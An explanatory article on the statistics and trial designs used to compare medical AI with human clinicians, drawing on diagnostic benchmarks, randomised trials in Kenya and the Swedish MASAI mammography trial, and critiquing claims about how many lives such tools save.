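Suppose a doctor and an AI system each diagnose the same 100 patients. The AI gets 75 diagnoses right and the doctor gets 65.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 60 | 15 |
| AI wrong | 5 | 20 |

In 80 cases, both were right or both were wrong. Those cases show how hard the test was, but not who is better at it. The evidence on that comes from the other 20, which the AI won by 15 to 5. *McNemar's test* asks how often so uneven a split would occur if each side were equally likely to win a disagreement. That is the same as tossing a coin 20 times and getting at least 15 heads or at least 15 tails, which happens 4.1% of the time. For larger samples, a simple formula gives nearly the same answer:

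chi-squared = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

Here *b* and *c* are the numbers of cases that each side got right and the other got wrong. The example gives 100 / 20 = 5, which is above 3.84, the cutoff for statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

If the totals were the same but the doctor and the AI disagreed about 50 patients, the split would be 30 to 20. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time. A paper that reports only "75% against 65%" therefore doesn't give readers enough information to judge whether the difference could be due to chance.

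McNemar's test also gives every disagreement equal weight. If the 15 cases that only the AI got right were sprained wrists and the five that only the doctor got right were heart attacks, patients would be safer with the doctor.

Recruiting more doctors does not make up for having too few cases. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared an OpenAI model with doctors from an earlier study on six diagnostic cases. The model scored 20.2 percentage points higher than doctors using conventional resources, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.4 to 40.9.

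### Hiding who answered

A marker who distrusts AI may mark its answers harshly, and those answers are often easy to recognise by their style. Brodeur and colleagues' main experiment, on emergency patients, used software to pull the diagnoses out of each answer, spell out the abbreviations and produce a ranked list of at most five. An emergency physician checked 100 of these conversions and found one mistake.

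Two doctors then marked the lists and guessed whether each came from a person or an AI. Each doctor answered "can't tell" for about 84% of them. One guessed correctly 14.8% of the time and the other 2.7%. If those are shares of all the lists, the first doctor was right about nine times out of ten when he or she did guess, so the source of some lists may still have been recognizable.

Reducing an answer to five names also removes the reasoning and any advice about treatment. To mark whole treatment plans, many researchers now use an AI system. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which different AI judges barely agreed on absolute scores (0.042 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Wu and colleagues, whose NOHARM test covers requests for specialist advice, got much better results. Their AI marker checked each plan against a list of steps that physicians had already rated, and it agreed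 with physicians about as well (kappa 0.80) as physicians agreed with one another (0.78). The task probably explains most of the difference, since finding a listed step in a plan takes less judgment than deciding how harmful the plan is.

### What three human baselines are worth

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has a language model play a panel of five doctors who debate what to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test of the system, which Microsoft extended for a paper in *Science* in October 2026. The table compares the human side of that first test, the emergency study and NOHARM.

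| | Nori and colleagues | Brodeur and colleagues (emergency patients) | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21 generalists in the US and UK | 2 internal medicine physicians | 101 US generalists |
| Recruitment | Method not reported | Method not reported | Online form, shared on social media and mailing lists |
| Tools | No outside resources | The written record | Web and reference works, with AI for some cases |
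| Time | No limit; average 11.8 minutes a case | Not reported | No limit reported |
| Cases | 56 published teaching cases | 79 randomly chosen patients admitted to hospital | 100 reworked requests for specialist advice |
| Weight given to severe errors | None | None | 24 times a mild error |

In the Microsoft test, each case opens with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI types questions and orders tests, and a separate AI system, the "gatekeeper," replies using the full case file. If the file doesn't contain a result, the gatekeeper invents a plausible one, because replying "not available" would hint that the request wasn't leading toward the diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged eight as potentially problematic, but concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

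The doctors got 19.9% of the cases right, and the best of them got 41%. The most accurate version of MAI-DxO got 85.5%. Nori and colleagues barred the doctors from searching the internet because the cases, which come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, are online with their answers.

The 2026 study shows how much the ban mattered. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* reports that on the hard cases, doctors scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online references, while the AI scored 83%. References therefore cut the AI's lead from 61 percentage points to 47. On separate, more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the doctors 47%, a lead of 33 points. Someone who saw only the hard-case comparison with unaided doctors would expect a lead nearly twice as large.

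A lead of 33 points is still large, but all these baselines measure doctors working alone. Nori and colleagues point out that a family doctor would refer a complicated cancer case to an oncologist, and ask whether AI should be compared with a whole hospital team, which neither version of the study included. The human scores are most useful as a baseline for a remote clinic with no specialists to call, and are too low to represent a teaching hospital.

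The Microsoft scores are also a poor measure of harm. An answer counted as correct if it would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged. All other answers counted as equally wrong, whether they named the right type of disease or would probably have led to harmful care.

Wu and colleagues chose more ordinary cases. They drew on 4,356 requests that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists electronically. Three physicians sampled cases that had enough detail and clinical significance, and specialists approved ten in each of ten specialties. Each of the 101 doctors wrote plans for six cases, using AI-free resources for two, a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for two, and any resources they liked for the other two.

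Generalists are a sensible choice because they are the ones who ask these questions. But the doctors were volunteers, and 47 of them already used AI daily or often, so they may not be typical. The patients in these cases were also due a reply from a specialist. Specialists wrote the answer key but did not take the test, so the study cannot show whether AI advice is better or worse than the specialist service it might replace.

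### Weighting errors by harm

NOHARM gives a mild error a weight of 1, a moderate one 8 and a severe one 24. Suppose good care for a patient involves one step that would be a severe error to omit, two that would be moderate errors and four that would be mild ones. The weights add up to 24 + 16 + 4 = 44. A doctor who recommends only the crucial step covers 24 / 44, or 55%, of the total weight, while one who recommends only the other six covers 45%. With equal weights, they would score 14% and 86%.

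The final score combines this coverage with a similar measure of how many recommended steps were appropriate. Wu and colleagues chose the weights because nearby values barely changed the ranking of AI models. They did not measure whether a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one, so the score is better for ranking systems than for estimating how much harm those systems do.

The finding that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases also needs careful interpretation. Someone who does nothing can err only by omission, so this figure is the share of cases with at least one step that all three raters considered severely harmful to leave out. Wu and colleagues warn against reading their harm rates as "real-world clinical event rates".

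The weighted scores also depend on a case's wording. Physicians picked changes that should have made no difference to the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history, and every AI model did worse on the altered cases. The doctors being tested saw only the original versions, so nobody knows how much the changes would have affected them.

### Replaying real cases

In a *replay*, an AI system works through the records of real patients without influencing their care. It can run while clinicians treat the patients, or afterwards from stored files. The cases have the messiness of real practice, and nobody has to write them up or invent test results.

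Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 model and two physicians on the files of patients who came to a Boston emergency department during a two-week period and were admitted. The physicians had not treated these patients. The model and the physicians read each file as it stood at three points and listed up to five diagnoses each time. The table shows how often their lists included the correct diagnosis or something very close.

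| Point in the patient's care | AI | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, after a nurse's assessment | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

By the time of admission, the file contained the emergency doctor's questions, examination findings and reasoning, the results of the tests that doctor had chosen, and the admitting team's assessment and plan. An AI that named the right diagnosis at that point could have read it in the file. The AI's score rose by 14 percentage points between arrival and admission, partly because of the work of the people who examined the patients. Even the file from arrival included a nurse's presumptive diagnosis.

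The two physicians read the same notes as the AI, so the comparison is fair. It shows who gives the better second opinion from a written file, but not that the AI could have replaced the emergency doctors, whose own diagnoses were not compared.

The final diagnosis also depends on what the treating doctors considered. If the AI suggests a rare infection that nobody tested for, it may be right and still be marked wrong. A replay can therefore underrate an AI system as well as overrate it. The file also doesn't show what would have happened if staff had followed the AI's advice.

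Microsoft's gatekeeper lets the AI ask its own questions but invents some of the answers. The company plans a study at a Boston hospital in which the AI could ask questions without getting invented answers. According to EconoTimes, patients will talk to MAI-DxO themselves, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the patients independently.

The size of the AI's lead in the emergency study is less certain than the percentages make it look. At admission, the AI was right for 63 patients and the better physician for 60. Even if the AI was right every time they disagreed, chance would produce a 3–0 split, in one direction or the other, a quarter of the time. On arrival, the AI was right for 52 patients and the same physician for 43. Chance would produce a lead that large, for either side, between 0.4% and about 31% of the time, depending on how many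 patients only one of them got right. The paper doesn't report that number.

The study included only patients who had been admitted, so it excluded anyone the emergency department had wrongly sent home. Brodeur and colleagues also note that emergency doctors often care less about the exact diagnosis than about who needs urgent treatment and who needs to be admitted.

In a separate experiment that came closer to measuring danger, Brodeur and colleagues counted how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses appeared on each list of diagnoses for 18 teaching cases. In the median case, an early version of o1 included 92% of them, not significantly more than the doctors. Brodeur and colleagues nevertheless claimed "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment" in the 2024 paper. *Science* published the study in April 2026 with 76 emergency patients instead of 79 and, according to the reference given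 by M3 Global Research, without "superhuman" in the title. The model dates from 2024, so newer systems would probably do better on the same cases.

### A checklist for the human side

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology. Its requirements for human baselines would suit medical studies just as well. Researchers should report:

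- how many people took part, what qualified them and how the researchers recruited them;
- how they performed, and any differences between their test and the AI's;
- the conditions they worked under and the resources they could use;
- if there was no human baseline, why not, and what the researchers used as a reference point instead.

Many researchers leave these details out. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests in which AI systems answer questions about images and found that 49 gave a human baseline. Only one of the 49 stated a time limit. Readers of the other 48 cannot tell whether people had ten seconds or ten minutes per question, a difference that could easily change the score.

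In Microsoft's 2025 study, the headline figures for the AI came from 304 cases, but the doctors saw only the most recent 56. The AI did somewhat better on those 56, so the mismatch made its lead look smaller, though it could as easily have made the lead look larger.

### From accuracy to a rate of harm

An accuracy score depends on which cases the researchers chose. The Microsoft teaching cases included no patients who were healthy or had harmless complaints. Nori and colleagues therefore could not measure false alarms, and they do not know whether the AI's advantage extends to everyday illness.

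An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose 20,000 people come to emergency departments with abdominal pain, and 2,000 of them need urgent treatment. Doctors miss 20% of the urgent conditions, and an AI system misses 10%. Whether the doctors or the AI missed the condition, someone notices in time for 80% of these patients, and a quarter of the rest are seriously harmed. The AI also raises more false alarms, and 1% of those lead to serious harm, such as from an unnecessary operation.

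| | Doctors | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent conditions missed | 400 | 200 |
| Misses that nobody notices in time | 80 | 40 |
| Patients seriously harmed by a miss | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms among the other 18,000 patients | 900 (5%) | 2,700 (15%) |
| Patients seriously harmed by a false alarm | 9 | 27 |
| All patients seriously harmed | 29 | 37 |

On a test that used only the urgent cases, the AI would score 90% and the doctors 80%, even though the AI harms eight more people than the doctors do. The AI would do less harm than the doctors only if its false alarm rate were below about 10.6%.

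The result also depends on how people respond to the AI. If staff trusted it so much that they noticed only 60% of its misses, those misses would harm 20 patients. The doctors' misses harm the same number, even though the AI makes half as many misses as the doctors.

To get from a paired test to a rate of harm, researchers would need to:

1. Include every patient who arrives with the complaint during a set period, including those who turn out to be healthy and those whom doctors send home.
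2. Record the clinicians' and the AI's answers at the point when someone has to make a decision, and let the clinicians use their normal tools.
3. Count misses and false alarms separately, and sort both by severity.
4. Find out how often people act on a wrong answer and how often someone corrects it in time.
5. Follow patients to estimate how often each kind of uncorrected error causes harm.
6. Multiply these figures for each kind of error, add up the results, and do the same for both sides.

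Paired tests can supply the second and third steps. The fourth step is harder because people don't always follow an AI system's recommendations. Doctors in the NOHARM study often left out the AI's good advice, and when they used the chat window, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages per case with it. The fifth step usually has the least evidence, and a wrong guess there would distort the total as much as it does in a national death toll. Trials in live care can avoid that guess by measuring what happens to patients.

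## Randomised trials and monitored use

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients to usual care or to care that involves AI. The rate of harm in the usual-care group is the human baseline. Researchers measure it in the same clinics and months as the rate in the AI group, so they don't have to take it from old records or scale it up to a whole country. If the groups are large, randomisation also balances them on unrecorded factors, such as how frail the patients were.

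A randomised trial compares death rates between groups, so nobody has to decide whether an error caused a particular death. If 500 of 100,000 patients die with usual care and 400 of 100,000 die with AI, the AI probably saved about 100 lives, although no one can tell which patients it saved.

### Patients, clinicians or clinics

A trial needs the fewest patients when it randomises them individually, but the same doctor may then treat people in both groups. In *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026), researchers at Ruijin Hospital randomly assigned 8,240 patients to usual care or to care assisted by an AI system called OrthoPilot. At least 42 doctors worked under both conditions. A doctor who learns something from the AI can later use it with usual-care patients, which makes the two groups look more alike than they should.

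*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of such learning at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Its AI Consult tool checks clinicians' notes during a visit and warns them about possible errors. The share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a serious warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study among clinicians who had the tool. It stayed at 45–50% among colleagues for whom the tool ran without showing its warnings.

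Researchers can measure this spillover by keeping some doctors away from patients who use the AI. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment with 179 doctors, 62 of whom saw only patients without access to an AI chatbot. The other 117 saw patients whom the researchers had randomly given or denied access. If the two groups of doctors prescribe differently to patients without the chatbot, seeing chatbot users has probably changed how doctors treat their other patients.

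In the later Kenyan trial of AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians rather than patients, because a clinician who had used the tool for one patient could not realistically ignore its influence when treating the next. Randomising whole clinics would also stop clinicians with the tool from passing on what they learn to colleagues without it, but it requires far more patients.

### Counting harm the same way in both groups

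An AI system can change what staff record as well as what happens to patients. If it prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, reviewers will see more evidence of careful work in the AI group even if the care is the same. Comparisons are more reliable when they use outcomes that don't depend on those notes, such as death or admission to hospital.

In the Kenyan trial, research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after their visit without knowing which group each patient was in. Two physicians, also unaware of the group, judged each reported problem. Of more than 9,000 patients, the researchers lost touch with 61 in the AI group and 29 in the other. Each group had only about 100 treatment failures, so even a few unrecorded failures among the missing patients could affect the comparison.

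Researchers also need to look for harms that usual care rarely causes, such as a clinician following invented advice or waiting for a tool that has stopped responding. The Kenyan panel reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious warnings and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A count like this helps developers fix the system, but the main comparison should still be of total harm, which includes failures nobody predicted.

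### How much worse the AI may be

A health service might accept an AI system that is no safer than its staff if the system is cheaper or reaches more people. The right test is then a *non-inferiority* trial, which checks whether the AI is not worse than usual care by more than a margin fixed in advance. The AI passes if the unfavourable end of the confidence interval is within the margin.

Finding no significant difference is much weaker evidence. Agweyu and colleagues found none in deaths and hospital admissions, but the confidence interval ran from 70% lower odds with the AI tool to 94% higher. They had not set a safety margin, and they warn against treating the result as proof that the two groups were equally safe.

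If usual care seriously harms 0.5% of patients and the non-inferiority margin is 0.1 percentage points, an AI system could pass while seriously harming almost one more patient in every 1,000. Across the roughly 35 million hospital admissions in the United States each year, that would be up to 35,000 more people, and whether that is acceptable is not a statistical question.

If *p* is the rate of harm in both groups, the number of patients needed is

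patients per group = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / margin²

The 1.96 limits an AI system that is exactly 0.1 points worse than people to a 2.5% chance of passing. The 1.28 gives a system that is as safe as people a 90% chance of passing, which statisticians call 90% power. The formula then gives 10.5 × 0.00995 / 0.000001, or about 104,500 patients in each group. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of patients needed.

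A system much safer than people needs a much smaller trial. If the AI harmed 0.25% of patients instead of 0.5%, a trial with about 6,400 patients in each group would give the AI the same 90% chance of passing. A company that says its system halves serious harm therefore can't easily argue that a trial would be too big.

These figures assume that researchers randomise each patient separately. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so 90 patients of one clinician provide less information than 90 patients of different clinicians. The *design effect* is the factor by which the trial has to grow to make up for this:

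design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the number of patients in each cluster (such as one clinician's patients), and ICC is the *intracluster correlation*, the share of variation in outcomes due to differences between clusters. The Kenyan researchers assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies an ICC of about 0.0056. The table applies that value to the trial of 104,500 patients per group.

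| Unit randomised | Patients per unit | Design effect | Patients needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1 | 1 | 104,500 |
| Clinician | 90 | 1.5 | 157,000 |
| Clinic | 1,000 | 6.6 | 690,000 |

The correlation within clinics could differ from the correlation within clinicians' lists, but even a small one is expensive when the clusters are large.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial made such a comparison without judging whether individual readings were mistakes. Between April 2021 and December 2022, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

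The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screenings. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 cancers) and 1.76 without it (about 93). The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening narrowly met the test for non-inferiority, because the researchers had set a margin of 20% and the upper limit of the interval was 18% above parity.

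Some interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram, and others grew afterwards. Because the trial randomly assigned more than 50,000 women to each group, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers that no one could have seen. Reviewers therefore didn't have to separate the two kinds by re-examining old images knowing where the tumour was.

Press coverage overstated the result. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reported a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The trial did record 11 fewer interval cancers with AI support, but chance could easily explain that difference. The trial is good evidence that AI-supported screening isn't much worse than two radiologists on this measure. AI support also cut the radiologists'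 reading workload by 44%.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports that AI-supported screening also detected more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 without AI. That is an increase of 1.4 per 1,000, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers probably would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may have helped some women, but others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. The share of cancers detected by screening rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but most of that rise also comes from the additional detections, so it doesn't show how many of them were useful.

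### Two studies of one tool in Kenya

Penda Health has tested AI Consult twice, measuring a different main outcome each time. The study by Korom and colleagues gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics and compared 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing who had used AI. The panel found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. OpenAI, whose model the tool runs on, funded the study, selected the physicians and helped with the analysis.

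The physicians disagreed about as much as reviewers of hospital deaths do, with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29. Random disagreement would probably have made the benefit look smaller, so it can't explain the result. The greater problem is that they were rating notes, so better writing may account for some of the largest improvement, which was 32% in taking and recording the patient's history and examination.

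The published figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool. Yet only 4.3% of patients from those visits who answered a follow-up call eight days later said they weren't feeling better, compared with 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool. The difference was not statistically significant, and more than 60% of patients didn't answer. Most of the errors evidently did no harm that patients had noticed by then, so a 13% fall in errors does not establish a 13% fall in harm.

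Agweyu and colleagues then ran a trial of nearly the same tool in 16 Penda clinics, from April to July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a diagnosis missed. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the rest.

After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate was higher with the tool, probably because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the other. If the researchers had set a 20% margin in advance, as in Sweden, the tool would have passed on the adjusted figures but failed on the raw ones, because failures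 could have been roughly 40% more common with AI, even before allowing for clustering. The result would have depended less on the adjustment if the researchers had split each clinic's clinicians equally between the groups, as the earlier study did.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers planned for treatment failures to halve, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a 15% fall, in line with the earlier fall in rated errors, would have required about 95,000 patients, ten times their target.

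### AI with less supervision

In Sweden and Kenya, a clinician still made every final decision. There is much less evidence on AI that acts more independently. In one 2026 pilot trial, researchers randomly assigned 60 people with heart failure to care from either doctors and nurses or non-medical staff guided by an AI assistant. After 12 weeks, the AI group was on better drug treatment and had been in hospital less often, but 60 patients are far too few to compare rare harms.

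A larger mammography trial tested an AI system that cleared low-risk scans without a radiologist, although all 31,301 women also had a standard double reading. The AI approach found 15% more cancers. It would also have called back about 15% more women for further tests, and failed to meet the trial's margin for that outcome.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes how Google tested AMIE, a chatbot that questions patients before they see a doctor, at a primary care clinic. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), supervising physicians watched all 98 conversations and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3%. The study had no comparison group, so it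 provides no human baseline.

Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a randomised study with Included Health, an American healthcare provider. A later Google Research post, *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, describes the study as ongoing.

Utah is testing an AI system from the company Doctronic that renews prescriptions. Doctronic agreed that physicians would check the system's decisions in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill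 pilot program in Utah*. These figures don't include how often one physician would agree with another, so we can't tell from them whether 91% is good.

About three months into Utah's Doctronic pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Even if none of the 1,250 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 0.24%. By October 2026, Utah had pilots with three more companies (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

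### When one model fails everywhere

Suppose each of 1,000 doctors has a 1% chance each year of picking up a dangerous habit, such as using the wrong dose for children, and each who does harms ten patients. In a typical year, about ten doctors will have the habit and harm about 100 patients. Now suppose their 1,000 clinics all use one AI model that has a 1% chance each year of developing the same fault after an update. It harms nobody in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 patients in the other year. The average is still 100 a year, but a one-year trial would almost certainly miss the problem.

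Even a large number of patients can provide little information about such a risk, as the design effect shows. If the ICC is 0.001 and 1,000 doctors treat 100 patients each, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.001, or about 1.1, and the 100,000 patients provide as much information as about 91,000 independent ones. If one model treats all 100,000 at the same ICC, the design effect is 1 + 99,999 × 0.001, or about 101, and they provide only as much information as about 990 independent patients.

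That second figure applies to predictions about other models or future versions. Data from 100,000 patients are still good evidence about the same version working under the same conditions. But a trial of a single model can't measure how much models differ, because it contains only one cluster.

Penda Health had a mild shared failure when it introduced AI Consult. The tool had worked well in testing, but its answers slowed sharply when many clinicians used it at once, so advice no longer arrived in time. Engineers had to rewrite part of the software. A trial in a single clinic would probably not have revealed the problem, because the load came from all the clinics combined.

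### Releasing AI in stages

A health service can limit the damage from such failures by introducing AI gradually:

1. Run the AI silently on live cases, as in a replay, and compare its advice with what clinicians did.
2. Let it advise or act while a clinician approves every decision.
3. Give it to a randomly chosen share of clinicians or clinics, and count harm in both groups.
4. Expand its use, but keep a group without AI for as long as that is ethical.

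The human group has to run at the same time as the AI group. If a bad flu season doubles deaths, a comparison with last year would make the AI look responsible, so the comparison should be with nearby clinics during the same season. Researchers should also record which tools the human group uses, including any AI.

Stopping rules need to be set before the first patient is treated, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away bad results. Suppose the human rate of serious harm is 0.5%, or about five in the first 1,000 patients. A rule might pause the AI if 11 or more of those patients were seriously harmed. That rule would pause a system as safe as people 1.4% of the time, one that caused twice as much harm 42% of the time, and one that caused three times as much 88% of the time. Because it would miss a doubling of harm more than half the time, the service has to keep checking as patients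 accumulate. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm, so the thresholds should allow for that.

The Kenyan trial had an independent safety board that reviewed results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. The researchers had to report deaths and other serious events to the board within 48 hours. In Sweden, the MASAI researchers ran a safety analysis on the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes this analysis as evidence that cancer detection had not declined.

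Results also go out of date. Agweyu and colleagues tested a May 2025 version of GPT-4o and call their findings a "temporal benchmark" because newer models may behave differently. A new version should go back to silent running and then to a limited release, even if it scores better on fixed test cases.

Comparing each version only with the one before it can hide a cumulative increase in harm. If usual care harms 0.5% of patients and each of five successive versions is 0.1 percentage points worse than the last, the fifth harms 1.0%, twice the human rate, even though every version might have passed its own non-inferiority trial.

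The human baseline also changes over time. An AI system that harms 0.4% of patients is safer than clinicians who harm 0.5%, but not if better training and tools reduce the clinicians' rate to 0.3%. If clinicians lose skills by relying on AI, their rate could rise instead. A service should therefore measure the human rate again after any large change in staffing, training or tools, and keep the original figure for comparison.

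### When a trial is impossible

Some harms are too rare for a trial of practical size to detect, and others take too long to appear. The MASAI trial published its final results nearly five years after enrolling its first patient, while companies now release new models every few months. Sometimes nearly every clinician already uses the AI, leaving too few to form a comparison group that works without it.

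If a service has already decided to introduce AI everywhere, it can still randomise the order in which clinics get it. In a *stepped-wedge* trial, all the clinics start without AI and switch to it at randomly assigned times. Researchers compare clinics that have switched with those still waiting, and allow for changes over time that affect them all. The design also suits places with no doctor, where it would be hard to justify withholding AI permanently but the service can't reach everyone at once.

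If randomisation isn't possible, the next best design is to compare clinics that adopt AI with similar clinics that don't, before and after the change. Suppose serious harm falls from 0.60% to 0.45% in the clinics that adopt AI and from 0.55% to 0.50% in the others. A before-and-after comparison of the adopting clinics alone would credit AI with the whole fall of 0.15 percentage points. Subtracting the 0.05-point fall in the other clinics leaves an estimated effect of 0.10 points. This estimate is right only if both sets of clinics would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if the best-managed clinics adopted AI first. Researchers can check whether the two sets followed the same trend in earlier years.

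For scans, researchers can use a paired design with new patients, in which the AI and the radiologists read the same scans. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes one such trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 93% to 104%. But every woman in such a study benefits from whatever either side finds, so no group depends on the AI alone, and researchers can't compare interval cancers as they did in MASAI. They can do so only after release, as in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme. If radiologists choose when to use the AI, though, they may use it on easier or harder scans, and the comparison has to account for this non-random selection.

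## Checking a published claim, with numbers

Advocates of medical AI sometimes forecast how many lives it would save by halving a death toll. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's website, introduces a podcast with the chief executive of Aidoc, a medical AI company, by asking whether AI could "cut those numbers in half", including 370,000 deaths a year from diagnostic error. The introduction describes all these deaths as preventable. Newman-Toker and colleagues gave an almost identical estimate but did not claim that all the deaths were preventable. By the same reasoning, if medical error kills 250,000 people a year, which is the more familiar figure, AI that halves error would save 125,000 of them.

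Pearl told a medical conference that clinicians should ask not whether AI tools are perfect but whether using them broadly would save lives. Answering that question takes a subtraction:

net lives saved = deaths from error × share AI could address × reduction achieved − patients exposed × new fatal harm per patient

The first half of the formula estimates how many deaths AI would prevent, and the second half estimates how many it would cause. To arrive at 125,000, an advocate has to assume that AI could address every fatal error and would never kill anyone.

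### What could fill each term

| Term | Assumed value | Evidence that could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from error | 251,454 or 22,165 | Reviews of patients who died |
| Share AI could address | 40% | The errors behind those deaths, matched to what the system does |
| Reduction achieved | 50% | Randomised trials that count deaths |
| Patients exposed | 35.4 million | Hospital admission records |
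| New fatal harm per patient | 1 in 5,000 | Monitored use among a known number of patients |

The first death toll is the average that Makary and Daniel calculated from four older studies, and the second is the Yale estimate from reviews of hospital deaths. The 40%, 50% and 1 in 5,000 figures are assumptions chosen for illustration.

The share depends on the kind of AI. Bates, Levine and colleagues (2021) reviewed 392 studies in *The potential of artificial intelligence to improve patient safety* and expected AI to help most with harm from drugs, deteriorating patients and diagnostic errors. They expected only a moderate effect on infections, blood clots and falls, because existing precautions already work when staff apply them well. Their forecast predates the current generation of AI, and most of the algorithms had not been tested on outside data.

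Broad categories of error can make the share that AI could prevent look too large. *Patient-Safety-Related Hospital Deaths in England* analysed 2,010 deaths reported as safety incidents and attributed 35% to mismanaged deterioration. One of those patients arrived at 11.30, had no blood sugar check when a nurse assessed him or her at 12.15, and apparently had no repeat observations until 19.50. An AI alarm could have warned staff that readings were overdue, but it could not have reacted to readings that nobody took. Some errors happen before the patient reaches the hospital. *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* notes that in one English study, events before admission accounted for 13 of 52 preventable deaths.

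The best evidence for the reduction would be a randomised trial in hospitals. The Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues took place in primary care and measured treatment failures, not deaths. Its best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) describes a hospital study of COMPOSER, an AI sepsis alert. The death rate fell by 1.9 percentage points, or about 60 fewer deaths a year, after two emergency departments switched it on, though this was only a before-and-after comparison.

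If the reduction comes from a trial that compared all deaths, it already accounts for any deaths the AI caused. Subtracting those deaths again would count them twice.

Patients exposed means everyone whose care the AI could affect, including the great majority who would never have suffered a fatal error.

### Why new harm is the hardest term to fill

Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, found no "single denominator-based estimate of AI-related harm" in the medical literature. They cite an analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, 16% of which described actual harm. That percentage is a share of reports, so it doesn't show how many patients used the devices safely. Hospitals can now report AI errors to ECRI, a patient safety organisation (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Those reports will have the same limitation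 unless someone also counts the patients exposed to the AI.

A low number of reports may also reflect underreporting. The Federation of American Scientists' *In Honor of Patient Safety Day, Four Recommendations to Improve Healthcare Outcomes* cites a US government finding that fewer than 5% of medical errors reach reporting systems. If AI errors killed one patient in 5,000, a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year would have four such deaths annually. At a 5% reporting rate, it would file one report every five years.

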